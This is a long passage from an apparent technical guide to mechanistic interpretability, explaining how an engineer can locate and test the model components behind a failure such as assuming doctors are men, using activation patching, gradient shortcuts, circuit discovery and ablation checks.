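Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several measures, which takes little extra compute once the model has run. Agreement between the measures is reassuring. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared two very different measures on Llama-3.1-8B and found nearly the same heads and neurons with each.

### Kinds of part

The engineer still has to choose which parts of the network to search. Searching smaller parts can give a more precise answer, but there are more of them, and some kinds can be searched only after someone has trained another network to find them.

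| Part | What it can isolate | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | The stage at which something happens | A few dozen to test | Contains many unrelated functions |
| Attention head | Movement of information between tokens | About a thousand in Llama-3.1-8B | One head may do several jobs |
| Neuron | A small step in a feed-forward block | Hundreds of thousands to test | Mixed meanings |
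| Direction or subspace | A property spread over many neurons | Labelled examples or a search | The model may not use it |
| SAE feature | A property nobody specified in advance | Training an SAE for each layer studied | Depends on how the SAE was trained |
| Transcoder feature | A step in a feed-forward block's computation | Training a replacement for each block | May reach the same output by another route |
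| Weight | A single connection | Billions to test | Rarely has a clear meaning alone |

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) states that an exact search testing k parts on n examples takes about n × k runs of the model. With 100 pairs of prompts, that means 3,200 runs for the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, about 100,000 for its heads and about 46 million for its neurons. A shortcut is to use gradients to estimate how much a small change in each activation would affect the output, which covers every part with two forward passes and one backward pass. Such shortcuts aren't always accurate enough. In early trials for *Failure by Interference*, they failed to find circuits that accounted for the models' handling of parentheses. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with large parts and moving to smaller ones inside the regions that matter.

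Neurons have recently become more attractive parts to search, because a few hundred of them can be enough to preserve a behavior. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on sentences such as "The athlete that the managers", which should continue with "like" and not "likes". They let about 200 neurons work normally and froze all the others at their average activations, and the model's preference for the right verb form barely changed. Many researchers had assumed that neuron circuits would be far larger than circuits of SAE features, because each neuron can respond to several things.

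This is partly because the neurons were measured before the feed-forward block's second matrix, which mixes them together. Earlier comparisons used the block's output, after that matrix. Measuring before it made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with SAE features. But a small circuit is not necessarily easy to understand. Each of the 200 neurons may still have other uses, so an engineer who altered them could change much more than the model's use of verbs.

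A direction can pick out a property that no single neuron represents. The engineer might average the activations for sentences about men, subtract the average for sentences about women, and test whether moving activations along the resulting direction changes D. This takes little compute, but the direction will also reflect any other differences between the two sets of sentences. A wider search over all possible directions may find one that changes the answer when the engineer moves activations along it, even though the model hardly uses that direction in normal operation.

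### Faults of SAE features and transcoders

SAE features have several faults that matter for repair. One is splitting, in which a larger SAE divides a concept among several features. A small SAE might have a single feature for doctors, while a larger one has separate features for surgeons, family doctors and doctors in television dramas. An engineer who switches off one of these may leave the failure in place for the other kinds of doctor. A related fault is absorption, in which a general feature doesn't activate where a more specific one already covers the case. A feature for men might not activate on the word "father" because a separate feature covers fathers. It would then look irrelevant to a sentence about a man.

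Barez and colleagues also list duplicate features, features that never activate, and features that change from one training run to another. The last is a particular problem because two engineers studying the same model with different SAEs could blame different features even if neither made a mistake in the search. The cause of the model's failure may also lie in the part of an activation that the SAE does not reconstruct. Arora and colleagues allowed for this by including that part as a component in their SAE circuits, though nobody can say what it represents.

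Features may also fail on new data. An SAE learns from activations on its training texts and may have no good feature for something rare in them, such as the shorthand in medical notes. A feature's label, such as "male pronouns", can fit the examples a researcher looked at but fail elsewhere. The engineer should check the feature on failing cases from the real product before relying on it.

A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict a feed-forward block's output from the block's input, using a small number of active features. This lets researchers trace how features in one layer lead to features in the next, which an SAE at a single point can't show. However, the transcoder may learn to produce the same output in a different way from the block. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose logic was known in advance.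 Transcoders that could write to several layers replaced a chain of steps with a sum of single steps. The explanation matched the toy model's behaviour but left out the middle steps, so an engineer could not have used it to find and change one.

Weights avoid some of these problems because they belong to the original model, but there are too many to inspect individually. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) split a weight matrix into the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros, which creates units that each read from a few inputs and write to a few outputs. The product only approximates the original matrix, but fitting it took less than 1 percent of the data needed to train transcoders and similar replacements of equal accuracy. The resulting circuits also usually had fewer connections. The method worked on single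 matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters, but Yan and colleagues replaced all the matrices at once only in GPT-2 small.

### Models trained with sparse weights

Another option is to train a model so that its parts are easier to separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers removed as many parts as they could while keeping performance at a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

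One circuit, with nine connections, determines whether a piece of text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another activates positively for double marks and negatively for single marks. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there.

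A second circuit led the researchers to an error they hadn't seen. The circuit computes how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. A longer list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, and it did. Longer lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models, whose parts are more separate, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and they don't expect sparse models to catch up with the most capable systems. Some components still have mixed meanings, particularly in harder tasks. Removing weights from a finished model would take less computing power, but *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that doing this to an image model made its weights more modular but not its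 computation.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights have meanings that hold across all kinds of text. They deleted a weight, noted which predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. To pass, a rule had to recover most of the lost performance, and do so again on ten new samples of text. Among the non-zero weights, 15.0 percent had a rule that passed in one of Gao's models, and 9.6 percent did in a sparse model trained on children's stories. In two ordinary models the figures were 1.5 and 0.4 percent. Sparse training helps, but most weights still had no short rule that passed.

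The small circuits may also be misleading. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment on three language tasks and found clearly smaller circuits in two of them, including one where the model chooses "he" or "she" to match a name. Drori then applied the same procedure to a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had never learned this rule, but the procedure still found a circuit that got more than 95 percent of cases right. That circuit had about 30 parts, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task.

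In another test, the procedure searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. Many of the circuits it found failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The original model got 81 percent of those sentences right, so it can't have been relying on the method those circuits used. Drori attributes the failures to the procedure used to remove parts, not to sparse training itself. Before starting the search, an engineer working on the doctor example should include sentences that would expose a shortcut. The engineer should also avoid choosing a kind of part just because it gives the smallest circuit.

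## Finding the parts that cause the failure

Once the engineer has pairs of prompts, a number to track and a kind of part to search, they can start swapping activations between runs of the model. Researchers call this activation patching. Sandoval's transplant of the layer 10 heads was one example. Many other methods of locating a failure automate or approximate activation patching.

### Activation patching step by step

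In the doctor example, D is the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she". To test one component, the engineer does the following:

1. Run "The doctor said that" and calculate D. This is the failing run.
2. Run "The person said that", calculate D and save every activation. This is the contrasting run.
3. Run the doctor prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one. Later layers compute as usual from the altered input.
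4. Calculate D for this patched run and work out how much of the failure has gone.

share of the failure removed = (m_fail − m_patched) / (m_fail − m_contrast)

Here m is whatever number the engineer tracks, in this case D. A share of 0 means the patch left D unchanged, and a share of 1 means it lowered D to its value in the contrasting run.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that D averages 3.0 over many failing runs and 0.2 over the matching contrasting runs. The gap is 2.8, and patching two attention heads gives these (also invented) results:

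| Patched component | D | Share of the failure removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0% |
| Head A | 1.6 | 50% |
| Head B | 2.3 | 25% |
| Heads A and B together | 0.48 | 90% |

The shares removed by patching each head separately add up to 75 percent, but patching both together removes 90 percent. This could happen if both heads pass the same information to a later neuron and either head alone can keep it active, so the neuron switches off only when both are patched.

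The sum can also be too high. *Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) gives the example of a chain in which one component affects the output only through another. Patching either one removes the whole effect, so adding the two results counts it twice. Asiaee therefore uses single-component scores only to rank candidates, then patches the chosen set together to measure its combined effect.

A share can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A negative share means that the patch made the failure worse. Barez and colleagues warn that shares become meaningless when the two runs barely differ, because the formula then divides by nearly zero. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), which searches for the components that make a model open a citation bracket, avoids this by using only examples where the two runs clearly prefer different tokens. Its result may therefore not hold for less clear-cut examples.

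The same study patches only the part of the prompt where the two runs diverge. In the doctor example, the engineer can skip the word "The", because the model reads from left to right and its activations there are identical in both runs. It is a good idea to patch the whole residual stream first. Patching it at the token "doctor" before layer 1 removes the entire failure, since that word is the only difference between the prompts. Patching it there after the last layer removes none of the failure, because the information can no longer reach the final token. The share of the failure that patching removes drops at the layers where attention heads move the information to later tokens, so the engineer can search those heads one by one.

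### Direct effects, indirect effects and the direction of the copy

Activation patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cause among the routes it takes. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied it to gender bias in GPT-2 models, a problem much like the doctor example. Write m(p, q) for the value of D when the prompt is p but head A has the activation it would have on prompt q. Then:

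total effect = m(doctor, doctor) − m(person, person) = 3.0 − 0.2 = 2.8

indirect effect = m(doctor, doctor) − m(doctor, person) = 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4

direct effect = m(doctor, person) − m(person, person) = 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4

The total effect is the change in D from writing "doctor" instead of "person". The indirect effect is the part of that change that depends on head A's activation, and dividing it by the total effect gives the share in the table. The direct effect is the part that bypasses head A. The name is a little misleading, because this part may still pass through many other heads and neurons.

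Defined this way, the indirect and direct effects always add up to the total effect. The engineer can also copy in the opposite direction, from the doctor run into the person run. Suppose this raises D from 0.2 to 0.6. The indirect effect is then only 0.4, and adding the direct effect of 1.4 gives 1.8 instead of 2.8. As *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) points out, the GPT-2 study measured the indirect effect in this second way, and the two effects are then guaranteed to add up to the total only in linear models. For the most influential heads in GPT-2 small, they still added up to roughly the total. When the researchers intervened on all the heads at once, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in every model except the smallest, so attention heads carried most of the bias in the larger models.

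Copying head A's activation from the contrasting run into the failing run tests necessity, meaning how far the failure depends on that activation. Copying in the other direction tests sufficiency, meaning how far the activation can bring on the failure while everything else stays normal. With the invented numbers, half of the failure depends on head A, but head A alone can produce only 14 percent of it (0.4 out of 2.8).

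If either of two heads could cause the failure alone, copying activations from a working run into the failing run one head at a time would miss both, because the other head would still cause the failure. An engineer planning a repair should therefore also copy from the failing run into the working run, since a head that the search misses can keep causing the failure after the repair.

Whether a component is "necessary" or "sufficient" also depends on which behaviour the engineer is explaining. Papers often call the two inputs "clean" and "corrupted". *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted one to find heads that affect how image-and-text models judge directions. A textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), states that a score near 1 in such a test marks a component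 as sufficient, which is true for the clean run's answer. If the clean run is the one that works, the same score shows that the faulty activation was necessary for the failure. The textbook also calls the resulting causal claims definitive, which is too strong, since other components can compensate for a patched one and some patches mislead.

### The gradient shortcut

Patching every neuron of a large model exactly takes too many runs to be practical. Attribution patching, the gradient shortcut, replaces the runs with an estimate:

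estimated change in m = (a_contrast − a_fail) · ∂m/∂a

The first factor is the change the patch would make to a component's activation. The second is the gradient, the rate at which m changes with each entry of the activation. The two forward runs supply all the activations, and a single backward pass through the failing run produces the gradients for all the components at once, so the only remaining step is to multiply the two factors for each component.

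The estimate assumes that m changes linearly. Suppose a later head gives 99 percent of its attention to "doctor". Softmax is almost flat at that point, so a tiny change in head B's output would hardly shift the attention, and the gradient is close to zero. A real patch makes a much bigger change and might move the attention to another word. The estimated effect would then be close to zero even though head B matters.

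Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, worked out where most of the error comes from. Let δ be the change in the activation and H the matrix of second derivatives of m, which describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation moves. Then:

true change = estimated change + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

Zhang and Wang found that the middle term depends mainly on the rest of the network, through which the change has to travel, rather than on the nonlinear function inside the patched neuron. The curvature of the whole path was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature produced errors of more than 750 percent, much worse than making no correction.

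The researchers compared the shortcut with exact patching in 14 combinations of model and task, using models from GPT-2 small to Gemma-2-9B. For the five most important components, the average error was between 7 and 69 percent of the range of true effects. It was 15 to 22 percent on the task of choosing the right name, where the contrasting prompt swapped one name for another. It was largest on factual recall, at 42 to 69 percent, but there the contrasting prompt replaced a word with a random token. A well-matched pair such as "doctor" and "person" may therefore produce smaller errors than the factual recall tests did.

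Even a moderate error can hide a component. One head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the shortcut, so an engineer who followed up only the shortcut's top 20 heads would have missed it.

Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by calculating the middle term, which takes one more backward pass for each component they correct. To save time, they correct only the components where this term is large relative to the original estimate. In GPT-2 small, this gave 97 percent of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28 percent of the computation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correction cut the error on the name task from 20 to 8 percent, and applying it in five smaller steps cut it to 4 percent. On factual recall, even five steps cut the error only from 53 to 49 percent. In one model, a single-step correction doubled the error on the name task.

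The shortcut can fail almost completely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested it on models that control robots. In one of them, π0.5, the correlation between the estimated and exact effects was 0.089, not significantly different from zero. For one set of altered instructions involving directions, the shortcut predicted its largest positive effect, but exact patching gave a negative one.

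The usual advice, which *Agentic Large Language Models* repeats, is to screen all the components with the shortcut and then patch the best candidates exactly. This removes components that only seemed important, but it can't recover ones that the shortcut ranked too low. Patching whole layers exactly helps guard against such misses and takes little compute, since there are few layers. If a layer has a large effect but the shortcut found nothing in it, the engineer should search that layer's heads exactly.

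### From single parts to circuits

Patching head A changes the input of every component after it, so the engineer can't tell from the result whether head A raises the logit of "he" itself or passes information to a later component that does. Path patching tests one connection at a time. Because the residual stream is a sum, the engineer can replace head A's output on the failing prompt with its output on the contrasting prompt in the input of just one later component. Every other component still receives head A's original output. If this removes nearly as much of the failure as patching head A everywhere, the connection accounts for most of head A's contribution to the failure.

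The drawback is the number of connections. Llama-3.1-8B has more than 500,000 pairs of heads and feed-forward blocks in which one can feed the other.

Automatic Circuit Discovery, or ACDC, uses path patching to build a circuit without a person choosing each test. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, patching one connection at a time and checking how much the metric changes. If the change is below a threshold, it deletes the connection. Otherwise it keeps the connection and examines what feeds into it. The remaining connections form the circuit.

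The result depends on the threshold and on the order of the tests. Suppose either of two connections is enough to cause the failure. The algorithm drops the one it tests first, because the other still causes the failure, and then keeps the other because the failure now depends on it. Testing them in the other order would give a different circuit. In both cases, an engineer who cut only the connection in the circuit would still see the failure in the full network.

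Edge attribution patching applies the gradient shortcut to connections. For each connection, it multiplies the difference in the sending component's output between the failing and contrasting inputs by the gradient at the receiving component. Scoring every connection takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A more careful version uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient at several points between the two inputs. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package that collects these methods, recommends this version as the default.

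Arora and colleagues used another variant, RelP, to find their small neuron circuits. It calculates gradients while treating the attention shares, the scale of each layer normalisation and part of each neuron's nonlinearity as constant. This removes most of the curvature that makes the plain shortcut inaccurate, and takes one backward pass where their version of integrated gradients took ten. For sentences beginning "The secretaries near the cars", RelP selected neurons that made sense. One in layer 17, selected at "secretaries", responds to plural nouns in several languages. Another in layer 29, selected at the last word, where the model has to choose the verb, responds before forms of "be".

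Other methods use training to learn which connections the model can do without. Barez and colleagues report that these methods usually find smaller circuits, but that the results vary with settings such as the learning rate.

### Attribution graphs

The circuits described so far consist mostly of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, which nobody can interpret at a glance. An attribution graph links features instead. Barez and colleagues describe the best-known version, Circuit Tracer, which Ameisen and others introduced in 2025. It works on a replacement model, in which cross-layer transcoders (transcoders that can write to several later layers) replace the feed-forward blocks.

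The software runs one prompt and records which features are active. It then freezes the attention shares and the normalisation scales at the values they had on that prompt. With these fixed, and leaving out routes through other features, the contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is a simple sum:

contribution of s to t = z × Σ (r · J w)

Here z is the strength of the source feature and w is the direction it writes at a given layer. The matrix J describes how the residual stream and the frozen heads carry that output forward, and r is the direction the target feature reads. The sum covers every layer at which the source writes before the target reads. Software then removes weak connections and may group similar features, because the full graph is too large to read.

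For the doctor prompt, such a graph might show a feature for medical jobs feeding a feature for men, which then makes "he" more likely. An engineer can build the graph without a contrasting prompt, which helps when a good one is hard to find, but the graph then also includes whatever makes "he" more likely after any noun. Because the attention shares are frozen, the graph can't show why a head attended to "doctor". The graph also describes the replacement model, so the engineer still has to patch or steer the original to check whether the same steps occur there.

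Arora and colleagues built similar graphs from ordinary neurons, without training a replacement. They studied questions about the capital of a given city's state. Small groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handled the step from the city to its state, and changing those neurons' activations changed the model's answer.

| Method | Cost for each pair of prompts | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | One run per component | Effect of each component |
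| Path patching | One run per connection | Effect of each connection |
| ACDC | One run per connection tested | A single circuit |
| Edge attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Scores for all connections |
| The same with integrated gradients | Several times as many passes, often five | Scores for all connections |
| Attribution graph | Passes for a single prompt, after training the transcoders | Graph of features for that prompt |

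### How the methods rank

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing such methods on equal terms. Its four tasks are choosing the right name, adding and subtracting, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and answering school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, starting with a thousandth of the model's connections. The researchers replace everything outside the circuit with activations from a contrasting prompt and measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives:

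f = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

The "empty" circuit is the model with every component replaced. A circuit that preserves the full preference has f = 1. One of the benchmark's two scores is the average distance between f and 1 across the circuit sizes, so lower is better. It suits debugging because it counts components that work against an answer as well as those that support it. Averaging the published scores over the 11 combinations of model and task that most methods could run gives this ranking:

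| Method | Average distance from the full model |
|---|---|
| Edge attribution with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.07 |
| Edge attribution | 0.08 |
| Edge attribution with integrated gradients over activations | 0.09 |
| Edge attribution with average activations as the contrast | 0.19 |
| Attribution for whole components, with integrated gradients | 0.32 |
| Attribution for whole components | 0.39 |
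| Information flow routes, which involve no intervention | 0.61 |
| Random scores | 0.72 |

The choice of contrast mattered more than the choice among the three best methods. Whole components do badly partly because the scoring counts each one as equivalent to all its outgoing connections.

Exact patching of connections, which was computationally feasible only in the two smallest models, gave surprisingly uneven results. It scored 0.02 on the name task in GPT-2 small but 0.49 on the same task in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that using fewer examples to save time may have hurt its performance. They also point out that testing connections one by one may not predict the effect of changing many together, just as the separate shares of heads A and B did not predict their joint effect.

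Later entries improved some of the scores modestly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. One team averaged the results of several methods and got the best results on the other score, which rewards circuits for supporting the right answer. Another team discarded connections whose effect changed sign when it resampled the examples. This matched or slightly beat the best earlier distance in four of the nine cases the team entered and was at most 0.03 worse in four others. In the ninth, the colour questions in Llama, its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain edge attribution. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports results comparable to edge attribution's on three tasks. RelP averaged 0.08 on the Llama models, the same as plain edge attribution.

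The ranking may not carry over to other tasks. Mueller and colleagues did not include ACDC in their table. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that, in models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79 to 99 percent of the full model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from edge attribution with integrated gradients kept 2 to 15 percent. The gradient method needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections to match ACDC.

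The benchmark is also limited as a guide to debugging, because it uses only combinations in which the model gets at least 75 percent of the answers right. It therefore measures how well methods explain successes. A method that finds the circuit for adding two numbers may not reveal why a model adds them wrongly.

A separate part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find a specified variable, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. If a researcher replaces the right feature with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. In Llama, the best method trained directions specifically to produce such changes and succeeded 65 percent of the time in its best layer. The success rate was 58 percent for selected entries of the ordinary activation vector and 55 percent for SAE features. In Gemma, SAE features succeeded 44 percent of the time and the trained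 directions only 35 percent. Across all the tasks, Mueller and colleagues found no advantage for SAE features over the ordinary entries.

### Where a skill is active and where it is stored

All these methods show where information affects the output during a run, but the weights that produce that information may be elsewhere. For example, a head can be essential only because it carries information that earlier neurons computed.

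*Weight Patching* (April 2026) tests for this by copying weights instead of activations between two versions of a model, one from before it was trained to follow instructions and one from after. Both receive the same input, such as a request to write an answer in capital letters. The method first finds a direction in the later version's activations that represents the instruction. It then copies the weights of one head or neuron from the later version into the earlier one and measures how much closer the earlier version's activations move to that direction. For comparison, it copies the same component's activation instead.

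In Llama-3.2-3B, copying activations pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed to neurons in the early layers. Further tests on the capital letters task supported this distinction. Disabling a few of the middle heads badly damaged the trained model's performance. Transferring those heads to the untrained model restored little of the skill, while transferring the early neurons restored much more. Across six instructions, the neurons found by tracing the inputs to the top 20 heads overlapped by an average of 35 percent with those found by copying weights. This overlap is consistent with early neurons producing a signal that the heads collect and pass on, but it leaves much of the route unexplained.

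The exact search took more than five days on three graphics cards to cover all the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. A gradient estimate took about five seconds, but only 53 percent of its top 1,000 neurons matched the exact list. The method also needs a second model with the same architecture, and it can find only weights that differ between the two. An engineer has such a pair if the model began to assume that doctors are men after fine-tuning. Without an earlier version that behaves well, the engineer can use path patching to trace what feeds into head A. If head A only passes on a link between doctors and men that early neurons added to the stream, changing head A would leave the link available to other heads.

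Asiaee's *Specialist Mediators* (November 2026) also compares a model before and after fine-tuning, but copies only activations. Asiaee fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a small open model, on 1,024 examples of school mathematics, general knowledge or biomedical questions. The score was the probability that the model gave to the reference answer, on a logarithmic scale. Asiaee then copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the original, choosing among 384 attention heads and 24 feed-forward blocks. The top five components recovered 93 percent of the improvement on general knowledge, 103 percent on biomedicine and 34 percent on mathematics. (Above 100 percent, the patched model did slightly better than the fine-tuned one.)

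The fine-tuned model had learned hardly any new medical knowledge for the five components to hold. It answered "yes" to 99.7 percent of the biomedical test questions, and its accuracy on general knowledge stayed near chance. The score also included the marker that ends an answer, which accounted for 89 percent of the improvement on general knowledge and about 60 percent on biomedicine. So much of what the five components carried was the habit of giving a short answer and stopping. On mathematics, where the marker accounted for only 6 percent of the improvement, 16 components recovered just 69 percent of it.

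Asiaee also tested whether the located parts are a good place to train, using adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. With the number of trainable weights held equal, adapters in the layers selected by patching did worse on mathematics than adapters in randomly chosen layers, with an average error of 1.31 against 1.28. Adapters spread over the whole model did best, at 1.23. On the other two subjects, adapters in the patching-selected layers did slightly better on average, but the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. The comparison may put patching at a disadvantage, because Asiaee chose the layers by the scores of their attention heads, although most of the top five components were feed-forward blocks.

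## Testing whether the located parts are responsible

Asiaee's test on general knowledge showed that a search can produce a high score and still leave the engineer with the wrong idea of what the parts do. The engineer should therefore try to disprove the localisation before changing the model.

Suppose the search identified heads A and B as the cause of the doctor failure. If the heads don't matter, disabling them will lower D no more than disabling two random heads. If other parts also cause the failure, the model will still assign "he" the higher probability with A and B disabled. If the heads matter but do something other than what the engineer thinks, predictions based on the explanation will be wrong for new prompts. If the intervention itself created the effect, a different intervention on the same heads may give a different result.

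### Disabling the parts, and keeping only the parts

Researchers call disabling a part ablation. They overwrite its activation with a value that should carry no information about the behaviour, such as its activation on a contrasting prompt. Barez and colleagues define two scores, in which m is the average of the tracked number over many failing prompts:

necessity = 1 − m(located parts disabled) / m(intact model)

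sufficiency = m(everything else disabled) / m(intact model)

In the invented example, patching A and B together lowered D from 3.0 to 0.48, so their necessity is 0.84. (The earlier figure of 90 percent measured D against the contrasting run instead of against zero.) If D is 1.2 when the engineer disables everything except A and B, their sufficiency is 0.4. The failure depends heavily on the two heads, but they can't produce all of it alone, perhaps because early neurons supply the link between doctors and men.

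Low necessity is more worrying for a repair than low sufficiency, because it means that much of the failure will survive the repair. An engineer who has found only part of a chain of causes can still stop it by breaking one link. Barez and colleagues note that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behaviour.

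Copying the located parts' activations from the failing run into the working run also tests sufficiency, but less strictly. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the copied signal can reach the output through connections outside the circuit. Replacing the signal on every connection outside the circuit blocks these routes.

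An average can also hide the fact that some of the responsible parts haven't been found. Heads A and B might account for the whole failure on "doctor" and "lawyer" but none of it on "pilot". Barez and colleagues suggest reporting coverage, the fraction of prompts on which disabling the parts changes the tracked number by at least a set amount. The next step is to search for the missing parts on the remaining prompts.

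### Random parts and chance results

General damage to a model can also lower D, so the engineer should repeat the tests on random sets with the same number of parts, as Barez and colleagues recommend. If only 3 of 1,000 random pairs of heads lower D as much as A and B do, the effect of A and B is unusually large. The comparison is fairest when the random heads come from the same layers as A and B.

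The simplest control for a direction is to make a change of the same length along a random direction. This is a weak test, because most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to anything the model uses. A stricter control is to shuffle the labels on the examples, such as "man" and "woman", and recalculate the direction by the same method.

The engineer should also check whether the parts affect only the failure. Barez and colleagues measure specificity by dividing the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on all the behaviours tested, including the target, ignoring signs. If disabling A and B shifts D by 2.5, a comparable score for verb agreement by 1.5, and one for recalling names by 1.0, specificity is 2.5/5.0, or 0.5. A figure this low suggests that the heads also contribute to other behaviours and that altering them will have side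 effects.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) sets out three statistical tests for a whole circuit:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a given input. If the circuit did better on 70 of 100 prompts, chance would produce so uneven a split less than once in 10,000 times.
- **Independence.** Once the researcher removes the circuit, the performance of what is left should have no statistical relationship to the full model's performance. If there is one, some of the relevant information lies outside the circuit.
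- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should significantly change its performance, or the connection is unnecessary.

Testing many connections requires a correction for chance. With 50 useless connections and a 5 percent threshold, two or three would look important by chance. A poor circuit can also pass the equivalence test if the engineer uses too few prompts to detect the difference.

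### When other parts take over

A network can partly make up for the loss of a component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond. On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because later layers build on earlier ones.

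In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to raise the answer's logit much more than before. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. For the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Other layers compensated more when the replaced layer had contributed more. At layer 23 of 32, that layer's direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance in the compensation.

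Compensation can make an important part look minor. If a head adds 1.0 to D directly and other parts make up 70 percent of the loss, disabling the head lowers D by only 0.3. Comparing the head's direct effect with its total effect reveals the compensation. The 70 percent figure comes from McGrath and colleagues, who disabled whole layers of a single model on facts it knew, so it may not apply to one head that causes an error.

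*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment on mice that suggests how to find the backup. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons on both sides of its brain signal which movement is coming. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not return before it was time to move. Either side could hold the plan and restore it in the other. For the doctor failure, the engineer should likewise disable A, then B, then both, and include any head whose direct effect grows when A is disabled.

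Disabling a part can also make it look more important than it is. Silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts the bird's song, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden silencing disturbs regions downstream. Ablating part of a network can similarly disturb later layers by giving them an input unlike any they received in training.

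### Patches that open an unused route

Patching a direction changes only the part of an activation that lies along it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows how this can produce the expected answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. The simplest example is a network with three hidden units that just returns its input x:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

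Only the third unit passes the input on to the output. The first varies with the input but can't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is zero for every input. If we run the network on 3 and patch in the activation from a run on 5, along the direction halfway between the first and second units, the hidden units change from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The patch changes the output without changing the third unit, because the difference in the first unit between the two runs makes the second unit nonzero. This makes it look as if the direction carries the input.

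The researchers found the same effect in GPT-2 small's choice between two names. They trained a direction in the neurons of layer 8's feed-forward block to switch the model's answer, although earlier work had found that this block contributes little to the choice. Patching the direction removed 46.7 percent of the model's preference for the right name, while patching all the block's neurons strengthened the preference by 8 percent. The block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation can't affect anything later in the model. When the researchers removed the part of their direction that lay in those dimensions, its effect fell to 13.5 percent. In a similar check, the effect of a direction in the residual stream fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 percent. A value above 100 percent means that the model now prefers the wrong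 name on average.

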